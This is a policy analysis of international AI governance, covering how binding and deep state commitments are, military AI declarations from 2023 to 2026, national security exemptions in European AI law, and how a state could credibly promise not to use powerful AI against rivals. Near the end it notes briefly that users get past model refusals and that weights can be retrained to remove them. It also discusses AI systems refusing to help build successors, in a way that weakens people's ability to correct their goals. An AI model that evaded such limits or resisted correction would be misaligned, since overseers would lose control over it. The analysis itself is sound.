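A commitment's strength is usually judged by its legal form. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues measure that form along three dimensions in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). **Obligation** is whether a rule legally binds the state. **Precision** is whether the rule defines unambiguously what the state must or must not do. **Delegation** is whether third parties such as courts have authority to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

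Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A national court can give meaning to a vague phrase such as "due care" over many cases. Few international bodies have that power, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, states usually interpret for themselves the vague norms that govern them.

Even a law that a regulator enforces can be imprecise about AI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Act's drafters defined "serious incident" before they added rules on general-purpose models, and did not adapt it. The definition includes deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. In one incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, only the clause on property and the environment plausibly applied.

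But a rule's legal form does not show how much the rule demands. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out stringency, because a non-binding declaration and a treaty can have the same content. They also use an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. If drivers normally go 50 miles an hour, a sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, while a precise limit of 55 will not.

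Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this the centre of their argument. They were answering what they call the managerial school, which had found that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They did not dispute the finding, but compared it with counting wrong notes at school concerts. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. States also choose their commitments, so high compliance may only show that they chose easy ones.

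They called the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Abbott and colleagues classify the Protocol as binding and precise, yet it may have required little change, so legal form and depth need to be assessed separately.

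Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to lower it. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They also found this pattern in actual trade agreements, since the World Trade Organization combined deeper commitments with stronger enforcement.

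The managerial school replies that most breaches result from ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity and events outside a government's control, and it recommends help and openness instead of punishment. The EU's official reason for postponing its high-risk AI rules was of this kind, that standards and supervisors were not ready. Downs and colleagues also concede that some deep agreements contain little enforcement. The START agreements cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, but Downs and colleagues are unsure how deep these agreements really were, because the Soviet system that had built the arsenal was collapsing.

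*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is one proposal for a deep AI treaty. It would halt dangerous advances in AI capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. For states that now treat faster progress as a national goal, *g* would be very large. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that such a treaty would need severe enforcement, and that high compliance with a declaration like New Delhi's would be no evidence of whether states would keep the treaty.

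### Five questions for a state's commitment

Together, the payoffs, the dimensions of legal form and the warning about depth suggest what to ask about any AI commitment by a state:

1. Who is bound?
2. What must change?
3. Who outside can check and enforce?
4. What does breach or exit cost?
5. Are defence and intelligence covered?

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. This duty may be good regulation, but it does not bind governments, so a rival state cannot learn from it how a European government will behave with its own AI.

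In 2023, the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) revised Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the old and new texts line by line and noted that a requirement to "ensure" how weapons perform had become a softer requirement to "provide sufficient confidence" (Scharre 2023). But the revision also tightened the rules in one respect, by adding a geographic limit on how a weapon engages targets.

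Contrary to some common beliefs, the directive prohibits no autonomous weapons, does not require a human in the loop when troops use force, and does not regulate research or prototypes, according to an insider's account in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. It may still lead the military to test its weapons more carefully, but a reader who took it for a ban would greatly overestimate what the Pentagon has given up.

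Whether outsiders can check compliance depends partly on what the rule covers. For more than two decades, tankers discharged many times more oil at sea than international limits allowed. From 1978, a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues report almost perfect compliance.

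Computer chips are the part of AI most open to physical inspection. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared two ways of checking where AI chips are. An inspector can visit, or a server in a known place can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. They found the timing method more cost-effective and recommend adding a small number of inspections. Timing shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so it could help verify a limit on where chips go but would do little to verify a limit on what a state trains with the chips it has.

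The fourth question combines the breach cost with the cost of leaving, because a state that can leave freely has no need to breach. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. In the worked example, suppose the racing state races outside the pledge and the restrained state comes to fear falling behind, so its *g* rises from 2 to 7. A breach cost of 8 would still stop it from cheating, but if it can leave without penalty it will, because 7 is more than 6.

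*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress write into law a minimum of human involvement in lethal force. A statute would be harder to abandon than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own authority, as it did in 2023. Removing the statute would take another act of Congress, unless the drafters let the department waive the rule. The United States would be binding itself, though not making a commitment to any other country.

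Defence and intelligence need a separate question because the security motive, and therefore *g*, is strongest there. A pledge with a national security exemption leaves out the activities for which racing is worth 10 and covers those for which it is worth 2. Such a pledge can be precise, enforceable and fully kept, and still give a rival no reason to slow down. The exemption is also hard to police, because a government can adapt a civilian model for military use fairly cheaply.

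Even a rule written for the military can leave out much of what the military does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. A human still decides, but these systems already influence lethal decisions and can introduce errors and bias.

A strong answer to one question doesn't necessarily make up for a weak answer to another. If a commitment provides no means of detecting a breach, the expected penalty is near zero, however severe the penalties are on paper. A commitment that omits the armed forces can't reassure a rival about war, however strong it is otherwise. Weak answers to all five questions don't prove a charge of washing either, because the signatories of a text such as the New Delhi Declaration may never have claimed to be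 restraining anyone.

### When non-binding words gain force

A defender of soft law can object that the five questions test a commitment only as it stands at signing, when it may gain force later. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that even a non-binding declaration can shape what states do and what they expect of one another, until the practice becomes customary law or the states negotiate a harder agreement. Soft commitments may also bring in the legal principle of good faith, which makes it more awkward for a state to object to later developments. The ozone rules, for example, began in 1985 with a binding convention that consisted mostly of exhortation. The detailed Montreal Protocol followed two years later, and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance came after that.

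Governments can also have honest reasons to start with soft law. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that it is often the better solution, since states can agree on it more easily and adjust it as they learn. The case for starting safety institutes without legal powers rests on the same reasoning.

The worked example suggests that making a commitment slightly more binding can matter. When the penalty for a breach is 1, even the restrained state cheats. When it is 3, that state complies, because complying gives it 6 and cheating gives it 5. A declaration could raise the penalty that much without becoming a treaty if it gradually gained reviewers, journalists who read it and officials whose careers depend on it. The racing state would need a far larger penalty to comply. This may also be why governments argue over the wording of nonbinding texts,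 as the delegates at UNESCO did. A state that expects a text to become more binding has to win the argument about wording early.

People tend to remember the declarations that hardened into binding law. Debates about soft law often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but rarely the communiqués that led nowhere. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether legalization is increasing in general. They note that the rules on whaling kept much the same legal force while their content changed, and that international rules on exchange rates became weaker when governments let their currencies float.

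The ozone case is also less encouraging for AI than it looks. If Downs and colleagues are right that the Montreal Protocol required cuts that producers were already willing to make, then the rules hardened easily because there was little to gain from racing. Soft commitments on AI would then probably harden first where states have least to give up, and last in weapons and intelligence. Europe's four red lines roughly followed this pattern.

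## Military AI declarations and national security exemptions, 2023 to 2026

Between February 2023 and February 2026, governments produced four declarations on military AI, none of them legally binding. Weapons and intelligence may be the last areas where soft commitments on AI become binding. Three of the declarations came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in order to widen a debate that had concentrated on autonomous weapons. The US government wrote the other one and unveiled it at the first of those summits.

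### What the declarations require of armies

A declaration's verbs are the quickest guide to what a government committed to. In the Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague, the endorsers mostly "acknowledge", "recognise" and "stress". They came closest to a commitment about weapons in paragraph 6, where they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also "invite states", which include the signatories, to develop national principles. Paragraph 8 already contains the main argument against restraint, that a country which adopts AI too slowly may end up at a military disadvantage, along with a warning that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm.

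The American text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, uses firmer verbs. It lists ten measures that states "should" take, and the endorsing states "will" implement them. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, and operators should understand a system well enough to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Armies should test their systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off one that misbehaves. The law of armed conflict does not spell out these measures, so the Declaration goes beyond existing law, though only as a political promise.

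Endorsing the Declaration required far less change from the United States than it would have from an army with no AI policy. Steene and Jenks (2023) published a clause-by-clause commentary on the Declaration, which Steene, the Pentagon's adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop. They trace the measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles, and their example of senior oversight is the review that Directive 3000.09 already required for autonomous weapons. The Declaration therefore had little depth for the United States, in the sense that Downs and colleagues gave the word, because it mostly described existing Pentagon policy. It is broader than the directive, however, since it also covers intelligence analysis, payroll and the software that advises commanders.

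Each endorsing state checks its own compliance. Its AI systems should be auditable by "their relevant defense personnel", which Steene and Jenks explain does not require that anyone outside the state's own defence establishment be able to audit them. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides what is appropriate.

Governments agreed on the next text, the Blueprint for Action, in Seoul in September 2024. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reprints it. The endorsers "commit" three times, to further discussion, to help for countries with less expertise, and to continued dialogue. They also stress that work on responsible military AI does not hamper research and development, which is close to promising that the Blueprint won't slow anyone's work. The most substantial passage calls for human control and involvement in all actions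 "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Harjani (2025), in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game*, considered the Blueprint a step forward but wanted governments to put resources behind it.

The Pathways to Action, which REAIM issued at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is the most practical of the four. It invites states and others to keep audit trails throughout a system's life, set up incident reporting, and give soldiers a structured training period before they use a system in operations. Under it, software that supports decisions should not replace human judgement. Some other provisions are weaker, asking states to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. It also calls on states to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires of its parties.

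Audit trails are probably the most useful of these measures, because an investigator could use them after a strike on the wrong building. But the Pathways text gives outsiders no right to see them. States share information with one another voluntarily, and only "where consistent with national security".

### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ, and official lists settle only some of the differences. For The Hague, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, while *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, reported more than 60. The United States and China were both among them. For Seoul, South Korea's Foreign Ministry reported 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China did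 not endorse the Seoul document, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

The number of countries reported as signing the A Coruña declaration kept rising after the summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) later counted 39, and an undated official list by Spain's Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), contains 45. Based on the official list, support fell by about a quarter from the Seoul summit, rather than the more than two-fifths suggested by the first reports.

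| Text | Strongest undertaking | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Work to keep humans responsible and accountable | 57, or more than 60 | Signed | Signed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Implement ten measures | 54 by March 2024 | Wrote it, later suspended the process | Absent |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | 61 | Signed | Declined |
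| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Keep audit trails and train operators before use | 45 | Declined | Declined |

The Political Declaration gained support quickly, growing from 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 to 45 less than two weeks later, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. By March 2024 it had 54, and according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants from 60 countries attended a first meeting, where the endorsers planned three working groups. But Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the United States had suspended its efforts. Although the United States had written the Declaration, it could stop leading the initiative with few consequences because it didn't have to withdraw from anything.

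### What a refusal shows

By 2026 the two leading AI powers had both declined to sign the most detailed REAIM text. Critics who call these texts empty have to explain such refusals, because every government should want a signature that improves its image without constraining it. The two powers may have feared a real constraint, faced political objections at home, or disliked the forum. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* found no official statements from states about their decisions.

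That article favours the first explanation, arguing that the missing signatures are inseparable from the move to more specific measures. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, also told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The timing gives this explanation some support, since the United States and China both endorsed the much vaguer New Delhi declaration on civilian AI later that month.

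However, the United States had itself written many of the same measures into the Political Declaration three years earlier, including testing, training and legal reviews. They would have constrained it in 2026 only if its policy had changed, which it may have. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that aimed to make the military more "lethal and efficient" and justified rapid adoption, so requirements that were easy to accept in 2023 might have been a hindrance by 2026.

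Ukraine's signature is harder to explain if the text imposed a real constraint. Ukraine was fighting a war in which both sides used AI, and few governments had more to lose from a rule that made their weapons worse. Perhaps it thought the Pathways measures would improve its weapons, or that solidarity with European supporters was worth a small disadvantage. Either way, it evidently did not expect the text to weaken it on the battlefield.

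Domestic politics explains the American refusal better. A new administration took office in January 2025 and then refused to sign the Paris summit statement, voted against a UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, and stayed away from the UN talks that followed in June 2026, even though these texts and forums were quite different from each other. It opposed the UN resolution on the grounds that letting the UN determine the future of AI grossly violated national sovereignty, an objection that would apply to anything the UN decided about AI.

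The American position also affected other countries. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the drop in signatures to strained relations between the United States and its allies. They argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. On this account, signing was risky because it might displease an ally, not because of what the text required.

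The Spanish list of signatories fits this account only partly. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not sign. They border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid limiting their weapons or annoying Washington. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia, and they signed.

China's record suggests that it objected less to the substance of the Seoul Blueprint than to the forum and the countries it would be joining there. China signed in The Hague but had already said that it preferred to work through the UN. It later voted for the UN resolution that the United States opposed, and supported a new UN process at the June 2026 talks. In November 2024, two months after China refused the Blueprint, President Xi agreed with President Biden in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a sequence that Harjani noted.

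The Lima evidence is weaker than it looks, because Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision. Those actions could include using AI to analyse satellite warnings of a missile launch. A state that wanted to automate its early-warning system could accept the Lima wording and refuse the Seoul wording, so the content might have mattered after all.

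A similar pattern appeared in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reported an agreement reached when the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave two versions of it on television. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, which would still let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of individual targets to software. Both governments had declined to endorse a text on human judgement in A Coruña, so their private agreement suggests that they do not reject all limits, though they may have accepted this one only because it was so loose.

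Russia's absence from the REAIM texts is not evidence about their content, because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. Its conduct under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is more informative. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under this treaty, whose members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported on the treaty's review conference, which ended two days after the meeting in Shenzhen. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the members will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. The word would have opened formal negotiations on legal rules, and Russia evidently expected those negotiations to have consequences.

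A state's refusal to sign a declaration is therefore poor evidence that the declaration would have bound it. Refusing can be as easy as signing, particularly for a great power whose voters like to see it stand apart. It is better evidence when a government bargains over particular words in a forum where it takes part, as Russia did in Geneva and delegates did at UNESCO.

### The exemptions in two binding texts

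Governments can also exempt their armies and intelligence services from the binding rules they sign. Both of Europe's main legal texts on AI contain a national security exemption.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors. The Act does not define national security.

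A system's purpose therefore decides which law applies to it. For example, Article 5 prohibits police from using a city's face recognition cameras to search a crowd live for a suspect, unless an exception applies. The Act does not apply if the domestic intelligence service watches the same crowd with the same cameras on national security grounds. The preamble closes some of this gap. A company that sells a system for both civilian and security purposes must meet the Act's requirements, and a military system comes under the Act if the police later adopt it, but the intelligence service's own use stays exempt in either case.

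The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes defence entirely. A party also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. That condition mostly repeats duties the state already has.

The national security exemption weakens the convention more than it weakens the AI Act, because the convention is one of the few AI texts that puts governments' own obligations first. Its parties must apply it to their own public authorities but have some choice about how to deal with private companies. The exemption excludes several of the public bodies that can do people the most harm.

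Critics say that national security exemptions undermine the promise to protect people's rights, because a government can avoid the rules by describing an awkward programme as national security. Defenders have three good arguments, which support some parts of the exemptions much better than others.

One argument is that the organisations lacked the authority to go further. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so putting an EU inspector in a national spy agency would have been legally doubtful as well as politically impossible. The Council of Europe's defence clause closely follows a sentence in its 1949 founding statute that was not written to protect military AI. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking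 national security. That case concerned orders to telecommunications companies to hand over data. EU lawmakers therefore had some room to regulate the companies that supply security agencies with AI, and they gave it up in Article 2(3).

The competence argument is weakest for the national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council's European Convention on Human Rights covers intelligence services and lets a state interfere with privacy for national security, but only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. A court can decide whether it met those conditions. The drafters of the AI convention could have required states to justify relying on national security in the same way, but they chose an exemption that a state need only invoke.

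Another argument for the national security exemption is secrecy. Much of the AI Act works through documents, outside assessments and a public register, and it would be absurd to list spying software publicly. But the Act already has authorities register high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a part of the database that the public can't see. A secret register for security agencies would also have been possible in principle, though many governments would have refused to share one with Brussels.

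Defenders also point out that other law still applies, since the law of armed conflict governs the use of AI in war and human rights law governs surveillance. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the first applications dated from 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the programmes, and the final judgment took almost eight years. Courts can apply general law only when somebody knows enough to sue. The testing and record-keeping that the AI Act requires would have produced evidence before a leak did.

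The exemptions are not safety-washing or ethics-washing in themselves, because they are stated openly near the start of each text. A mismatch between claim and conduct appears when a government cites the AI Act in response to a question about its army or intelligence service. The defence exclusions have a fairly solid basis. The national security exclusions are broader than the arguments for them justify, especially where they cover private suppliers and the surveillance of a state's own residents.

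### Secrecy, adversaries and falling behind

Defenders of the exemptions rely partly on reasons that a state has and a company supposedly lacks. If those reasons are sound, some of the signs critics use to detect ethics-washing in companies will be unreliable for governments.

When a company publishes nothing about how it tests its products, outsiders reasonably suspect that it tests them badly. The same silence is weaker evidence against a defence ministry, which has a better reason for secrecy. An enemy who learns that a targeting system confuses tractors with tanks in the rain could attack in the rain or use tractors as decoys.

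Companies also cite secrecy. Paragraph 23 of the Call to Action encourages them to share good practices while "bearing in mind national security considerations and restrictions on commercial proprietary information". Both kinds of secret can be genuine, but a company's secrets can be shown to a regulator. Drug regulators, for example, read confidential trial data to decide whether a medicine is safe. No inspector has that authority over a foreign army. At home, a parliamentary committee with security clearance can do some of this checking, and secrecy is a poor excuse where a government has such a committee but keeps AI from it.

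National security also justifies less secrecy than governments sometimes claim. It can justify hiding a weapon's weaknesses, but an enemy gains almost nothing from knowing that a review board exists, how many systems it examined last year or how many it rejected. The Pentagon already publishes Directive 3000.09. Claims of secrecy can also be wrong. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a crash that had killed civilians who were testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment and much about the aircraft's poor maintenance.

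A second difference is that a state's adversaries also read its promises. Suppose a government announces that a human must approve every strike by its drones. Its citizens are reassured, but its enemy learns that jamming the radio link will stop the drones from firing. The government might therefore follow the rule without announcing it. Companies rarely hide limits that make them look good, so a company that has announced none probably has none, but the same inference is much less safe for an army.

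Some companies also withhold information that hostile readers could use. Banks don't publish the thresholds that trigger a fraud alert, and AI developers don't describe their misuse filters in enough detail for people to get around them. But they can show these details to an auditor whom both they and the public trust. Hostile states seldom share a trusted auditor, although the Pathways text mentions facility visits and crisis communication arrangements.

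The need to keep information from adversaries explains why a military AI declaration is vague about technical details, but not why it is vague about obligations. An adversary learns nothing useful from hearing that risk assessments are now compulsory rather than something to "consider". Critics can fairly fault the governments that wrote a declaration for weak wording of this kind.

The third difference is that restraint is riskier for states than for companies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. Companies make the same complaint about competitors, but a company that loses the race loses money and may go out of business, while a state may lose territory and lives. Companies can also ask for a law that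 binds their competitors, but states have no higher authority to ask.

The fear of falling behind is a more serious argument from a state than from a company, but it justifies less than governments use it to justify. Many of the measures in the declarations carry no military penalty. A weapon that its operators understand and can switch off is a better weapon, and the Call to Action warns against adopting AI without enough testing. Their main drawback is the time they take. *Artificial Urgency* calls the fear of falling behind fabricated, which goes too far, since armies have seen AI succeed on the battlefield. It is more convincing on procurement, where it argues that rushing leaves too little time to check that a system is safe and does what its makers claim.

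The plea also assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither wants to hold back first and neither keeps an unenforced agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reject this assumption for the most advanced AI systems and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If racing is dangerous enough to the racer, each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Fear of falling behind would then be a reason to refuse restraint alone, but not to refuse an agreement that both sides could check. It is doubtful that the argument applies to ordinary military AI, because a better drone is useful to its owner in a way that an uncontrollable system is not.

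Rivalry between states is an even weaker excuse for exempting domestic uses. Intelligence services do compete with foreign ones, and a rule that slowed the search for a spy would do harm. But a rival gains nothing when a government has to test a system for errors before using it on its own residents, or tell a judge which system picked out a suspect.

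## Whether a state can bind its own future conduct, early 2026

Unlike a company bound by a contract, a state can usually repeal a promise it has made in its own law. Britain is an extreme case because, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority*, no Parliament can pass a law that a later one cannot change. A clause forbidding repeal would not help because, according to the Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023), a later Parliament could overturn that clause too.

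Other countries have constitutions that make repeal harder, and a treaty gives foreign governments grounds to complain. Neither helps much if a government has enough to gain by breaking its promise, and some people expect advanced AI to make that gain enormous.

### A promise not to trample

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. By powerful AI they mean systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Such systems might give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", letting it get its way against all others indefinitely. Patell and Guest call using that advantage to destroy another state's sovereignty "trampling". They think the advantage may be impossible, but a rival that feared it could still be tempted to attack first, for example by sabotaging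 American data centres.

The purpose of this kind of restraint is to help the United States avoid a war, not to do its rivals a favour. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

American companies, not the government, are building the most advanced systems, but Patell and Guest argue that a government promise can still matter because the government buys from these companies and rivals may not see much difference between the two. They cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It found that the writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

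### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest identify two reasons for a rival to doubt the promise. The **power shift** problem is that penalties that matter to a state today may not matter once AI has made it far stronger. The **type shift** problem is that a state's aims can change, because new people take office or those in office change their minds.

In the earlier example of a pledge not to race, a loss of 8 for breaking it was enough to make the restrained government keep it, but would not be enough for a successor that values racing at 10. If such a successor were elected, the pledge would fail even though nobody lied when signing it.

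If the original government stays in office but a new capability raises the value of racing to 100, cheating yields 98, and only a loss from breach greater than 100 would prevent it.

The loss from breaking a commitment can also shrink. It consists largely of lost trade, allies and trust, which a state may need less as it grows stronger. A loss of 12 would deter the successor that values racing at 10, but if the state's new strength halves that loss to 6, the successor races. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the country profited.

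Aims can change quickly even under one president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes a "remarkable about-face" in the White House in 2026, from aggressive deregulation to more concern about risk, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. A foreign ministry watching this shift towards caution would also have learned how fast American policy can change.

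### The argument in the appendices

Patell and Guest model the problem formally with two states. State A is on its way to a decisive advantage, which State B fears.

1. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal of size *m*.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks, which costs each side *c*, or waits.
3. If B waits, A gets the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs B *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. If A holds back, both sides get 0.

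In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 20 in a war. If an aggressive A dominates B, A gains 100 and B loses 200.

Suppose A ties its hands by accepting a penalty *m* that it pays only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A gets 100 − *m* by exploiting and 0 by holding back, so it holds back if *m* is at least 100. A restrained A holds back anyway. B can therefore wait, even though the penalty does not reveal which kind of state A is. The general condition is *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

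A sunk cost, which A pays at once whatever it does later, achieves nothing in this model. If A doesn't pay, B attacks and A loses 20. A restrained A will pay up to 20 to avoid this. An aggressive A will pay up to 120, because it also expects to gain 100 afterwards. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Installment costs, which A pays later regardless of its conduct, fail for the same reason.

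A reducible cost works better, like the deposit in the pledge example, and the condition is again *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

A signal reveals A's type in only one case. An aggressive A may think that leaving its advantage unused is dangerous because B could catch up. If it weighs that danger at 20 or more, and *m* is at least 120, it prefers an immediate war to signing, and its refusal to sign reveals that it is aggressive.

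Patell and Guest model type shift by giving a restrained A a probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gets its advantage. B then loses an average of *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> by waiting, so it waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. With these numbers, B waits if the chance is 10 per cent or less. The formula assumes that a government which turns aggressive will break the promise, but a penalty above 100 would still stop it. Type shift is therefore dangerous only if the newcomers value domination more than their predecessors expected when they set the penalty, which a power shift makes more likely.

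### Removing the option

All these signals leave the choice open but add a penalty for making it. A **foreclosure guarantee**, as Patell and Guest call it, would remove the choice, so the United States could not trample anyone even if it wanted to. In the pledge example, it would remove the option to "sign and race", so it would no longer matter whether racing was worth 10 or 100.

One such guarantee would be to build AI systems without the dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons. Another would be to build systems that have the abilities but refuse to use them, whoever asks. Patell and Guest think both would be very difficult.

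Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and also be satisfied that no secret ones existed. An AI with general scientific ability could make the discovery behind a weapon without ever working on the weapon itself. A system could also respect the limit but help build a successor that did not.

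Developers could try to make each system refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same limit. Patell and Guest warn that this would suppress people's ability to correct an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider essential to safety. It could also lock in badly chosen principles.

Another proposal would build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees. The stronger is that the balance of power among major states will stay roughly the same. The weaker is that a state's AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The weaker guarantee is closer to what Patell and Guest want, because it lets a country grow much richer and stronger but not disarm its rivals. The technology may take several years to develop.

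### What a government could start now

Patell and Guest sketch a set of measures that mostly do not need a technical breakthrough. One is diplomacy, which is largely non-binding talk, although repeated contact gives a rival fresh evidence about whether American aims have changed. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. This would not physically stop anyone, but a public process for changing the text would help others notice if the commitment were removed.

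The remaining measures are institutional. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop giving secret AI-derived weapons programmes "waived" status, which limits information about them to a few people on each relevant congressional committee.

Congress could also demand a greater say before a first strike, but Patell and Guest show how easily such a law could fail to cover AI-controlled weapons. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over any "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and finish within an hour. Congress could also narrow the exception for covert action, which lets a president notify only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

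None of these measures would do much alone, but several together might. More people would learn of a breach in time to object, so the state would be more likely to face consequences for it, and those consequences would be more serious. The measures could also backfire. For example, a rival could infer from a new rule for AI-derived weapons that the Pentagon expects to have some.

Patell and Guest treat three other mechanisms as speculative:

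- **Escrow.** The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. It could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, and a deposit that looks huge now may look trivial to a much richer country.
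- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to verify them, they would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them. It is easier to build a weapon that switches itself off over foreign territory, because it only has to know where it is.
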